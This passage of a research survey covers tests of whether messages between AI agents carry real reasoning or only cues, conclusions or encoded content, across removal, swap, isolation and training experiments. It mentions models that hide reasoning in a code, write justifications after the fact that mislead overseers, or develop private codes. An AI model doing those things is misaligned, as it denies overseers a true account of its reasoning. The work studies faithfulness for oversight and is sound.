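To validate the scores, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-weight model to have known faults. One version found the answer in its prompt and wrote a justification afterwards. Removing the justification made little difference, as expected, but this result was almost guaranteed because the prompt still contained the answer. Another version learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task before answering, so it had to do any useful work internally. The researchers expected this model to need some text but no particular text, and the replacement score identified it. A third version wrote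 in a code, and rewording the text exposed it, although that signal faded later in training.

Healthy reasoning should show a loss when the text is removed or replaced and no loss when it is reworded. A cue would show the same pattern. For example, a receiver may need the hint "look at remainders after dividing by 4", do worse when an irrelevant hint replaces it, and do just as well with "try it modulo 4". All three tests measure how the answer depends on the text, not how much of the reasoning a reader could find there. Liu and colleagues say that passing their tests doesn't make reasoning perfectly faithful.

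### If the receiver's reasoning is logged

Recomputation may seem harmless if the developer logs everything the receiver writes, because an overseer could read the receiver's own reasoning without needing to know whether the message contained it.

This works when the receiver can't reach the answer without writing the reasoning down. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which a small Qwen model scored 15 to 18% without written reasoning and at least 92% with it. On tasks like these, the receiver's log is likely more useful than the sender's message, because it comes from the agent that acts. The log also helps with cues, since the receiver has to write out what the cue omitted. It still has to be in words people can follow, and a person or a monitoring program has to check it before the receiver does anything irreversible.

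Logging doesn't expose the receiver's reasoning when the receiver can answer without writing any down. Basu and Chakraborty report that GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of medical questions with a single token, so its log contained no reasoning for those questions. A longer log can be worse if the receiver took its answer from the message and then wrote a plausible derivation. It would look to an overseer as if both agents had reached the conclusion independently, when only the sender had worked it out.

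A developer can get some idea of which situation applies by making the receiver answer without writing anything. If its accuracy drops sharply, the log probably contains work that the receiver needs. If it still answers correctly, the log may be an accurate account, but it doesn't have to be.

### What a reader may conclude

In this table, high dependence means that the answer changes if the tester removes the message or swaps it for the message from another example. A message is full if an outsider can recover most of the reasoning from it.

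| | Full message | Thin message |
|---|---|---|
| **High dependence** | The message sets out reasoning that leads to the answer, and the receiver needs something in it. Editing it will probably matter, but the receiver may be using only the conclusion. | The message is a cue or a bare conclusion. Blocking it will probably change the answer. The reader has to look for the reasoning in the shared material or in the logs. |
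| **Low dependence** | The message gives one way to reach the answer, which may not be the receiver's. Blocking it will probably change nothing, though a false conclusion in its place could still mislead the receiver. | The message reveals little about the reasoning, and the receiver can reach the answer without it. A harmless message is no evidence that the receiver's reasoning is harmless. |

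## Testing with facts that only the sender has

In an isolation test, the tester gives the sender a fact that the receiver doesn't have, then asks the receiver a question that depends on it. If the receiver is right much more often than guessing would allow, it must have got the fact through the message. The test removes any other way for the receiver to reach the answer, because as long as it has one, changing the message can't show where the answer came from.

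### Choosing the fact

The school's new gate code could serve as the private fact if the receiver has to tell it to the bus driver. This is a good test if four conditions hold. The code must be new, so that neither model can remember it from training. It must be hard to guess, so a machine draws it at random from 10,000 codes. The message must be the only way it can reach the receiver. And the receiver must need it, so the tester scores the code the driver gets, not how well the message reads.

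The number of buses would be a poor choice. Most school trips need fewer than ten, so the receiver would often be right by luck.

Cheng and colleagues express the main condition as a statement about independence. Let S be the private fact, X everything the receiver sees apart from the message, and Â the receiver's answer. If the message contains nothing about S, then

P(Â | S, X) = P(Â | X),

so the receiver's answers don't vary with the fact. With N equally likely answers, it is right 1/N of the time. If it learns the fact in a share r of the examples and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is a = r + (1 − r)/N, and therefore

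r = (a − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

With four options, an accuracy of 85% means that the fact got through in 80% of the examples. The formula doesn't hold if a bad message misleads the receiver or stops it from answering, since the receiver then does worse than it would by guessing.

The best way to measure the guessing rate is to run the sender with the fact, discard its message, and count how often the receiver still gets the fact right. Running the receiver with no sender is a weaker check, because some leaks appear only while the sender is running.

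### How the fact leaks back

Shared files are the most obvious leak. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had some teams of agents cooperate entirely through a shared file system, and counted a message each time one agent read another's file. If a tester blocks the messages between two programming agents but leaves them a shared folder, they still have a channel. A shared memory is also a channel, because the sender may save a note that the software later loads into the receiver's context. Neither leak shows up if the tester never runs the sender.

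Answer options can also leak information. A multiple-choice question shows the receiver the right answer, and the way the tester built the wrong ones may reveal which option is right. For one of their tests, Cheng and colleagues looked for rules that could pick the right option without the private fact. The best rule got 143 of 500 questions right (28.6%), compared with 25% expected by chance. Before running the test, they decided to trust it only if receivers without the fact scored 31% or less.

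When the facts come from real documents, it is harder to rule out that an agent learned them in training. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided the evidence for HotpotQA questions between two agents so that neither would have enough to answer alone. But HotpotQA asks about public facts, so an agent may remember some of the missing evidence from training. The main MASBench comparison is between free-form and structured dialogue, so it doesn't measure how much an agent could answer without messages from the other.

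In the *KVComm* tests (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025), the sender has a document and the receiver has only the question. The paper also tests the receiver with no communication, to measure what it remembers or guesses, and with the document in its own context, to measure how well it can do with all the information. Inventing the facts is still safer, because if the receiver remembers half the answers, only the other half can test the message.

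### Four invented pairs

The audit by Cheng and colleagues is the most thorough isolation test so far. Each example has a registry of four lines, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", in which the names and signal words are random seven-letter strings. Only the sender reads the registry. The receiver sees one of the signal words and four names labelled A to D, and has to choose the matching name.

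In LatentMAS, the agents are copies of one model and pass KV caches to each other. Just before the last agent answers, the researchers replace the cache it is about to use.

| Condition | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|
| Right | The cache made for this example |
| Mismatched | The cache made for another example in the same batch |
| No private fact | A cache from a sender that read a registry in the same format, whose pairs can't answer the question |
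| Zeroed | A cache of the same size in which every number is zero |
| Random | Noise with the same average and spread as the real cache |
| Text | The registry itself, in the receiver's own prompt |

The random cache was used only on ordinary benchmarks, which have no private fact to withhold. The text condition checks that the receiver can do the task once it has the registry.

Their main measure is the pairing effect, their name for the content gain in a replacement test. They ran the test both where the receiver needs the message and where it doesn't, which is new.

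In three runs of the 500 examples with Qwen3-8B, each using a different random seed, the receiver answered every question correctly when it had the right cache. With the cache that lacked the private fact, it answered 126, 122 and 117 correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. The pattern held for models from two other companies.

| Model | Right cache | No private fact | Mismatched | Zeroed |
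|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 498, 499, 498 | 116, 105, 120 | 42, 55, 37 | 20, 17, 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 500, 500, 500 | 126, 122, 117 | 53, 60, 53 | 8, 11, 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 500, 500, 499 | 110, 114, 117 | 62, 68, 75 | 47, 43, 50 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 425, 431, 420 | 108, 125, 129 | 115, 124, 123 | 0, 0, 0 |
| phi-4 | 499, 500, 500 | 110, 125, 118 | 64, 63, 67 | 0, 0, 0 |

Mistral-Nemo is the only model that scored well below perfect. It failed roughly a fifth of the examples with the cache but got at least 499 right with the registry as text, so it could do the task and the failures came from the cache.

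Most of the mismatched scores are well below chance because the receiver was using the other example's registry. About 64% of Qwen3-8B's answers would have been right for that registry. This inflates the pairing effect, which is 88.9 points for Qwen3-8B. The right cache adds 75.7 points over a cache with no private fact, which is the better estimate of how much the fact helped.

A list of nonsense pairs might suit a cache unusually well, so the researchers also hid the pairs in four-sentence paragraphs of ordinary prose. Qwen3-8B again got 500 out of 500 three times. With no private fact, it got between 20 and 31 right, far below chance, because about four fifths of its outputs contained no answer in the required form. Among the outputs that did contain one, it was right about a quarter of the time.

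### The same swap when the receiver has the question

The pairing effect nearly vanished on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver can see the whole problem. The table gives the effect in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals. The medical questions come from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) | not tested |
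| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) | +0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.44 (−1.06 to 0.18) | −0.04 (−0.66 to 0.58) | not tested |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −1.12 (−2.55 to 0.31) | −0.88 (−2.74 to 0.98) | not tested |

An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is small, because it starts from the hypothesis that there is no effect. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as some margin in either direction, which only precise data near zero can reject. For a single test at the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within the margin.

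In five runs of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, for example, the score with the right cache minus the score with the mismatched one was 0.4, 1.0, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.4 points. The average is zero and the standard deviation is 1.03, so the standard error is 1.03/√5 = 0.46. With five runs, the 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors, or 0.98 points, either side of zero. That is well within the margin of 2.8 points, so the result passes.

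All seven Qwen3 results passed. The two Mistral-Nemo results also had intervals within 2.8 points, but they did not pass because Cheng and colleagues used a stricter threshold to account for running several tests.

Before they saw their results, Cheng and colleagues set the margin at the average gain over text messages that Zou and colleagues reported. If the pairing effect is smaller than that gain, having the right example's cache can't account for all of it. But this margin is fairly loose. On the tasks Cheng and colleagues tested, LatentMAS's reported advantage ranged from −1.6 to 2.3 points, so an effect as large as any of these could have passed. Only two of the seven results would pass with a margin of one point, the standard that Zhang and Emu set in their audit.

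The intervals reflect only variation from the receiver's random sampling, because every run used the same 500 problems and the same caches. When the researchers resampled the problems as well, the seven Qwen3 intervals still lay within the margin, though one reached 2.72. Memorised GSM8K problems probably don't explain the result, since the pairing effect for Qwen3-8B was −0.64 points on 500 problems from the official test set.

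A broken channel would also produce a pairing effect of zero. The registry test largely rules this out, since the same channel gave the same models facts they lacked. The cache also reached the receiver on the benchmarks, because replacing it with random noise left Qwen3-8B with at most two correct answers out of 500.

The cache sometimes lowered accuracy, whether or not it came from the matching example. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B answered 95.6% of questions correctly with no cache, 88.3% with the matching cache and 88.1% with a mismatched one.

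### What zeroing a cache measures

Zeroing the cache lowered the MedQA score by 14.7 points, while mismatching it lowered the score by only 0.4. Cheng and colleagues then ran the receiver with no cache to find out what caused the 14.7-point drop.

| Cache | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Zeroed | 60.5% |
| None | 64.2% |
| Mismatched | 74.8% |
| Right | 75.2% |

Damage from the zeroed cache accounts for 3.7 points. Another 10.6 came from having any real cache, even one about a different patient. Part of that came from formatting. With no cache, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 outputs had no answer the scoring program could read, compared with 34 with the right cache. The sender's cache seems to have helped the receiver finish with a properly formatted answer, and a better prompt might have done the same.

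### A channel can fail even when the receiver needs it

Hiding a fact from the receiver doesn't guarantee that the message will supply it. Cheng and colleagues ran the registry test on two more systems, again with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. KVComm passes on the cache from selected layers only, 11 of 36 in this test. C2C uses a trained component to translate the cache of a different model, here Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy.

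| System | Right cache | Mismatched | No private fact | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% |

LatentMAS transferred the fact every time. KVComm's score of 31.6% means the fact got through in about 9% of examples. C2C showed no detectable transfer. It did much worse with a zeroed cache than with real ones, so a removal test alone would have made it look as if C2C were passing on information.

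When given the registry as text, the receiver got at least 498 of 500 right in both new systems, so the failures lie with the caches. The methods may still be useful elsewhere. Shi and colleagues found that KVComm did nearly as well as giving the receiver the full document, using as few as 30% of the layers. Their scores mostly gave credit for partial overlap with the right answer, and a receiver can often get a real question partly right from the gist. It can't earn partial credit that way when the answer is a random string. Cheng and colleagues also had to adapt KVComm to a model its developers hadn't set it up for. They tested C2C in one released configuration. In case its translator hadn't been trained on anything like a registry, they repeated the test in prose and got the same result.

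### Splitting the evidence in two

Gazzaev and colleagues used isolation to test a different kind of agent, built on diffusion language models. These models start from masked text and revise all of it over several steps. The agents sent each other four short vectors while they were still revising. The researchers trained a small encoder and decoder for these vectors and left the models unchanged.

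In the task with a chain of invented facts, the receiver was close to chance without the sender's message. The researchers also changed one fact in the sender's context without changing anything the receiver could see. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that the new fact implied in 72.9%. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy because the receiver switched to a specific answer that it could have got only from the sender.

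In another task, the receiver knows which of ten slots it needs a code from, and the other agent has the table of codes, so the receiver has to ask for the code. It got 100% of answers right when the agents could exchange messages in both directions, 9.8% with no messages, and 10.8% when they could exchange messages only once, at the end.

The researchers took their science questions from QASC, which gives eight options for each. Each agent got one of the two facts needed for the answer and four irrelevant facts, which the researchers had filtered to avoid revealing the answer. Both agents saw the question and the options. The receiver scored 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a wrong one.

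Random guessing among eight options would score 12.5% on average. By the formula given earlier, a score of 72.6% means that the receiver could answer about 69% of the questions without the sender's fact. It had the question, the options, one of the two facts, and whatever science it had learned in training. For most questions, the receiver already knew the withheld fact or could do without it, so only about 31% of the questions could test whether the message supplied that fact.

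The sender could probably answer most of the questions too, for the same reasons, so it may have passed on its answer rather than its fact. Training rewarded the encoder for preserving the answer to the QASC question, which makes this more likely. Two agents that each get most questions right can do better together just by comparing answers. That would fit the best result, 87.8%, which came when each agent worked alone and they exchanged one message at the end. It would also explain why a message from a question with a different answer lowered accuracy so much.

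The QASC result shows that the receiver used the content of the messages, but it is much weaker evidence that the missing fact passed from the sender to the receiver. The test with invented facts provides stronger evidence of this, because the receiver scored near chance without them.

### Tasks that force information across

A tester can avoid the problem with QASC by choosing a task where the sender's best guess at the answer doesn't help the receiver. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case where one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the customer received. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance that they match. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help, but the agents can tell whether the connectors match if they exchange the types. In a longer version with capacity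 and temperature limits, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

The number of bits two agents must exchange can depend on who speaks first. Suppose the sender has a table of K yes-or-no entries and doesn't know which one the receiver needs. There are 2^K possible tables, so if the message has fewer than K bits, at least two tables must produce the same message. Those tables differ in some entry, and a receiver asked about that entry will give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong for one. A message that always works therefore needs at least K bits. If the receiver first tells the sender which entry it needs, the request takes about log₂ K bits and the reply takes one. With 64 entries, the two messages total 7 bits instead of 64.

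Language models followed this pattern when each entry took up several tokens. With a limit of 64 tokens, the two Qwen models that Chu and Shen tested answered all 100 questions correctly when the receiver could ask first, and 74 when it couldn't. The advantage of asking first disappeared when a program packed the table into a compact code that fitted within the limit.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) derives how the number of messages grows for three kinds of task when each agent holds a separate part of the input. Each message is a single token.

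Recall tasks require the least communication between agents. If every agent knows the question and one of them has the answer, that agent can report it, no matter how many other agents there are.

Tracking a running state requires messages from every agent. The simplest case is deciding whether a string of ones and zeros, split among the agents, contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so if one agent stays silent, the agent that answers can't know the result. The number of messages therefore grows with the number of agents.

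In a multi-step lookup, such as finding the boss of George's friend, the number of messages the agents need grows with the number of steps. It is highest when two agents hold alternate facts, because each has to wait for the other's result before it can look up the next one. If the tester deals out the facts at random, only about half of the steps will cross from one agent to the other, so it is better to alternate the facts on purpose.

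The odd-or-even task is useful for testing because, if the digits are random, a receiver missing any agent's part can only guess, but it will be right half the time. Multi-step lookup among hundreds of names requires several messages, and a guess is unlikely to be right.

The bounds apply only because no agent has the whole input. A receiver that has the whole input needs no messages for any of these tasks, however many steps they take. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore leave out debate and voting, where several agents work on the same material. They point out that those methods can reduce random errors but don't extend what the system can compute.

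### From the test to the deployed system

An isolation test takes away the question and files that the receiver has in deployment. Without them, the receiver may rely on its messages far more than it normally would, so the test can't show how much it relies on them in deployment.

Cheng and colleagues have the clearest evidence for this. They repeated the registry test with the registry written into the receiver's prompt, keeping the examples and caches the same. The receiver now got all 500 examples right, whether it had the correct cache, a mismatched one, or one with no private fact. This change reduced the correct cache's advantage from about 76 points to zero. The researchers note that a receiver with a perfect score has no room to improve, so the test could have missed a small benefit from the cache.

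An isolation test measures what a channel can do, which helps explain a null result in a deployed system. If swapping messages changes nothing in deployment, the receiver may not need them or the channel may not work. A good score in isolation makes the second explanation much less likely.

A tester can also give one new fact to the sender alone and leave the rest of the system unchanged. In the bus example, both agents could keep the full problem, and the tester could tell only the sender that 60 pupils have dropped out, which reduces the right order from eight buses to seven. If the receiver orders seven, it took the correction from the message, even if it worked out everything else itself. This tests the deployed receiver with nearly all its usual inputs, so it can still rely on its own calculation instead of the message. The test only shows what happens when the sender knows something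 new, and the receiver may still bypass the message when the sender has nothing new to report.

### From lookup to longer work

Finding a name in a list of four is also much simpler than designing software or planning a trip. A channel that passes this test might still fail when the receiver has to combine many facts, and the registry can't show whether the channel carries the sender's reasoning as well as its facts.

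Some isolated tasks are harder. In one MASBench task, Chu and colleagues give each of five agents a new, randomly generated calendar that only that agent can see. The agents have to find a 20-minute slot when all of them are free. With structured notes and rules for the negotiation, the four models tested succeeded 42 to 63.5% of the time.

*Silo-Bench* has 30 tasks of this kind, including sorting numbers and multiplying matrices, with new random data each time. The best of the three models succeeded 36.9% of the time on average. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 15% to 49% of its single-agent success rate when the data was split between two agents.

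These scores don't show why the agents failed. The sender may have left out the fact, or the receiver may have got it and made a mistake. Liu and colleagues argue that in *Silo-Bench* the agents often gather enough information and then fail to put it together. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness but succeeded only 62% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because an agent can give a nearly correct answer without having all the information it needed.

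Chu and Shen recorded what reached the receiver, so they could check directly whether a message had arrived correctly. In one test, a 27-billion-weight Qwen model correctly received all 1,024 entries of a table but got 3 of 25 lookups wrong. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason. Without the record of what had arrived, the three errors would have looked like communication failures.

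Simple lookups are a good starting point because they require so little of the receiver that a wrong answer nearly always means the fact didn't arrive. For a longer task, the tester can make failures easier to interpret by also giving the receiver all of the sender's material. If the receiver still fails, missing information wasn't the problem, though a better message might help by organising the material.

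## Making the answer depend on the message alone

A private-fact test can show that a message delivered a fact, but the receiver may still have done all the reasoning. Suppose the tester withholds the bus problem from the receiver, and the sender sends only a copy of it. The receiver works out the answer and orders eight buses. The message passes the removal, replacement and isolation tests, although the sender did no reasoning.

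An overseer who reads this message learns which facts the receiver has, but not what it will do with them. This matters little in the bus example, but more when the same facts could lead to different actions, as with the failing test that a programming agent could fix or delete.

### Limiting what the receiver can work out

The receiver needs the facts to answer at all, so withholding more inputs would not help. The tester also has to limit the receiver's own computation, most simply by making it answer without writing any reasoning first.

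In a hypothetical test, the sender writes about 100 multi-step problems that the receiver never sees. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Message | Receiver can write out reasoning | Receiver must answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem, restated | 95 | 20 |
| Full working and answer | 97 | 96 |
| Working without the last step | 96 | 85 |
| Answer alone | 96 | 96 |

If the receiver can reason before answering, all four messages look equally good. If it must answer at once, the restated problem gets it only the 20 answers it can reach without writing anything down. But the bare answer still does as well as the full working, so this limit can't distinguish a message that contains reasoning from one that contains only a conclusion.

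He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a general result about the restated problem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. A longer input lets it do more things side by side, but not more things one after another. To get more steps, it has to write a token and read it back in. He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit C of a given fixed depth and limited size can reach:

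ceiling = max over C of P[ C(x) = y(x) ],

where x is a random problem and y(x) is its answer. Now replace the written reasoning with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question. Producing the replacement and answering from it takes a fixed number of passes. A fixed number of passes is itself a circuit of fixed depth, so the accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however anyone trained the model.

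The depth and size in this result depend on the model, and the result is most informative about problems that grow longer while the model stays the same. He and colleagues therefore tested it on a task with a known ceiling, which amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down each step were right every time, even with 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

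Nobody knows the ceiling of an ordinary benchmark, but replacing a model's reasoning with filler gives a rough idea of what it can do without writing. On MATH-500, this lowered the accuracy of four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights by 52 to 60 points, to between 13 and 33%. The models could still see the question, so the remaining accuracy is roughly what a receiver that has to answer at once would get from a message that only restated the question.

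### Markovian training

Viteri and colleagues built both limits into a training method. They first posted the paper in 2024, and the Hoover Institution lists it as a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. One model reads a question and writes a short piece of reasoning. The software then removes the question, and the same model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone, without writing anything in between. The method is called Markovian because the prediction depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning.

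The reward for a piece of reasoning r is

R = ln p_θ(answer | r) − ln p₀(answer | r₀),

where p_θ is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and r₀ is the reasoning that the frozen copy wrote for the same question. If the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen one gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Training maximises the average reward, J(θ) = E[R].

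The same weights θ write the reasoning and read it, so the gradient has two parts:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ ln p_θ(r | question) + ∇R ].

The first part makes the model more likely to write reasoning that earned a high reward, and the second makes it better at predicting the answer from the reasoning it has. In this report's terms, the method trains the sender and the receiver together, so the two could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Viteri and colleagues penalize reasoning to which the original model would assign a low probability. They also cap the reasoning at 50 to 150 tokens on these tasks.

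For comparison, they trained a second version in the same way but let it see the question when it predicted the answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in percent. SVAMP is a set of short word problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the addition task is to sum fifteen numbers below 100.

| Task | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question visible |
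|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Addition | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Removing the question lowered the score by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on MMLU, both too large to be sampling error. The other three differences are about a point each and could easily be chance. The average drop is 3.6 points, most of it from MMLU.

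The gains over the untrained model are less impressive than they look. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.2% on ARC-Challenge when it could see the question and some worked examples, so much of the rise from 36.1 to 79.9% probably came from learning to fit a useful message into 50 tokens. The method also doesn't work on every task. Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0 to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0 to 0.5% on the addition task.

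### Altering the reasoning

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting tokens, changing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or the end. The version without the question lost more accuracy on four of the five tasks, by 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On a separate task, continuing Wikipedia articles, its extra loss in log-probability grew from 0.24 nats with a fifth of the text damaged to 0.98 with all of it damaged.

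They take this as evidence that the model relies on its reasoning. It does, but the design nearly guarantees that. Deleting the whole message leaves the version without the question no information to answer from, while the other version still has the question. The answer would be just as sensitive to deletion if the message only restated the question.

The addition task is more revealing, because the version without the question lost 1.5 points *less*. Changing a fifth of the characters made each version lose about half of its correct answers, even though one of them still had all fifteen numbers. Presumably that version either couldn't add the numbers without written sums or relied on the damaged sums instead of the numbers. If it couldn't add them, limited computation was enough to make the message necessary while the input was still shared.

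### Could the sender solve the problem while reading it?

Any message that makes the right answer likely earns the reward, even if it contains no reasoning. The sender could work out the answer as it reads and write it down with an invented derivation, or it could put the question in the message and leave the receiver to solve it.

Viteri and colleagues reply that neither agent has enough computation for this. In the Wikipedia task the message is also too short, since the model reads 200 tokens and has only 50 to prepare for the next 100. In question answering the message has plenty of room for the answer, so they rely on computation alone. A hard problem takes more steps than the model can carry out while reading, so it has to use the message as working space. The receiver can't do the work either, because it must answer immediately.

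The network makes one pass for each token of the question, but these passes don't build on one another's finished output, because each layer reads only from the layer below. A question of 2,000 tokens therefore gives the sender no longer a chain of steps for thinking than one of 20. He and colleagues' analysis suggests that the argument is therefore stronger than a count of one pass per token implies.

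But the argument only covers problems that the model can't solve without writing, and it can solve most ARC-Challenge problems that way. When Wang and colleagues replaced the untuned Llama model's reasoning with dots, only 13.6% of its answers changed. So the clearest case where removing the question did no harm is also one where the sender can usually get the answer before it writes anything, and its message may be a justification composed afterwards. Viteri and colleagues accept this possibility, and claim only that the message is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors how the model got there. This is probably less of a problem for GSM8K, since even Kimi-K2.5, a far more capable model, could hardly ever answer its problems directly.

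*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same dependence on difficulty in tests that insert wrong steps into models' reasoning. As a task gets harder for a given model, the written text begins to constrain its answer. However, the text may still contain errors even when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers to school mathematics problems often come with invalid steps, and more often on the harder problems, where a model most needs to write out its reasoning.

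### Copying the conclusion

On the addition task, one of the trained model's messages lists fourteen correct running totals and then gives 761 as the answer. A receiver can copy 761 and ignore the rest. A message about the weights of two frogs also ends with the answer, 108 pounds.

Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that models do read reasoning in this way when they have to answer immediately. They had Qwen3-32B work on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, cut off its reasoning at different points, and forced it to answer.

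| Share of the reasoning kept | Kept text already states the answer | Model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The model answered correctly slightly less often than the text contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark, so the models seem to have picked out the sentence containing the answer rather than followed the argument.

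This needn't worry an overseer if the problem was too hard for the sender to solve while reading it. The sender had to write out the sums to reach 761, and in Markovian training everything it writes goes into the message. An overseer would have more reason to worry if the sender reasoned in a private log and sent only the result. Wang and colleagues warn that training a model to answer from its reasoning alone may push it towards text that simply reveals the answer.

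A tester can check for this by ending the message just before the stated answer, which leaves the receiver one step to do. In the addition example, the message would stop at 683, with 78 still to add. The tester should first confirm that the receiver can add 683 and 78. Otherwise, a failure could mean either that it had been relying on the stated answer or that it can't do the last step.

Wang and colleagues prefer masking the question to deleting it. They let the model write its reasoning normally, then block the answer tokens from attending to the question. With the same training, masking gave slightly higher accuracy than deletion on two science benchmarks (94.4% against 93.8%, and 86.8% against 85.6%) and a better overall score on their measures of dependence. But they acknowledge that the keys and values of the reasoning still contain information about the question, because the model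 computed them while the question was visible. Between agents, this would amount to sending a KV cache. To find out what the words alone convey, the tester has to delete the question and have the receiver process the text from scratch.

Deletion can also remove information the receiver needs to express its answer. A receiver may follow the reasoning perfectly but not know which option was B. Wang and colleagues therefore leave the options visible, and on true-or-false questions they hide only 80% of the question. Hiding all of it lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 71.4%.

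### Splitting the question up

An earlier method limits each receiver to a small piece of the problem. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) calls it factored decomposition. If the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model first writes a subquestion for each band, asking when it formed. Fresh copies of the model answer the subquestions in separate contexts, without seeing the original question or each other's work. The model can use these answers to write further subquestions. When it has enough answers, it gets the original question again, with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses an option.

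A copy of the model that receives only "When was the band Paramore formed?" can't slant its answer towards a particular conclusion on the original question. It still answers from its weights, though, and the last step isn't isolated, because the model that combines the answers also receives the original question and could ignore those answers.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks.

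| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle column helps show what the separate contexts contribute. Most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, which already reached 28.7% in a single context. Separating the contexts had a much larger effect on the other two measures, nearly doubling the sensitivity to cutting and reducing the damage from a wrong suggestion by about two thirds. It also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with the single context. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model scored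 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from a chain of thought.

Some of the loss came from subquestions that can't stand alone. A reader who hasn't seen the original question can't answer "How many members did it have?" Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions like this, fail to get an answer, and sometimes ask them again. *D²F-ReAG* (2026), a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, rewrites the remaining subquestions after each reliable answer, filling in missing names and unclear references. The drawback here is that each added detail also gives the reader more of the original problem to work from. Writing good subquestions also takes a capable model. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) judges that models with around 70 billion weights can do it fairly well and that weaker ones are less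 dependable.

The benefit looks smaller in newer models. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of factored decomposition on 100 questions designed to bring out social bias. They measured the correlation between how much each detail affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it. Factored decomposition raised this correlation from 0.78 to 0.83 in one model, from 0.73 to 0.78 in another and from 0.62 to 0.72 in a third, but the intervals overlapped heavily. They point out that the model sees the whole input when it chooses the subquestions, so a hidden influence can affect which ones it chooses.

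Their own method removes inputs instead. A model answers a question and explains its answer, an auxiliary model deletes every detail that the first model didn't say it used, and the first model answers the shortened question in a new context. If an explanation for choosing a nurse never mentions the candidates' sex, the shortened question omits it. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. In the second run, though, the model reasons from scratch. The first explanation limits which facts the model sees but not how it uses them, much as the restated bus problem did for the receiver.

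### Replacing the reader

Deleting a question from the receiver's context doesn't remove what the receiver learned in training, so the only practical remedy for a tester is to give the message to a different model.

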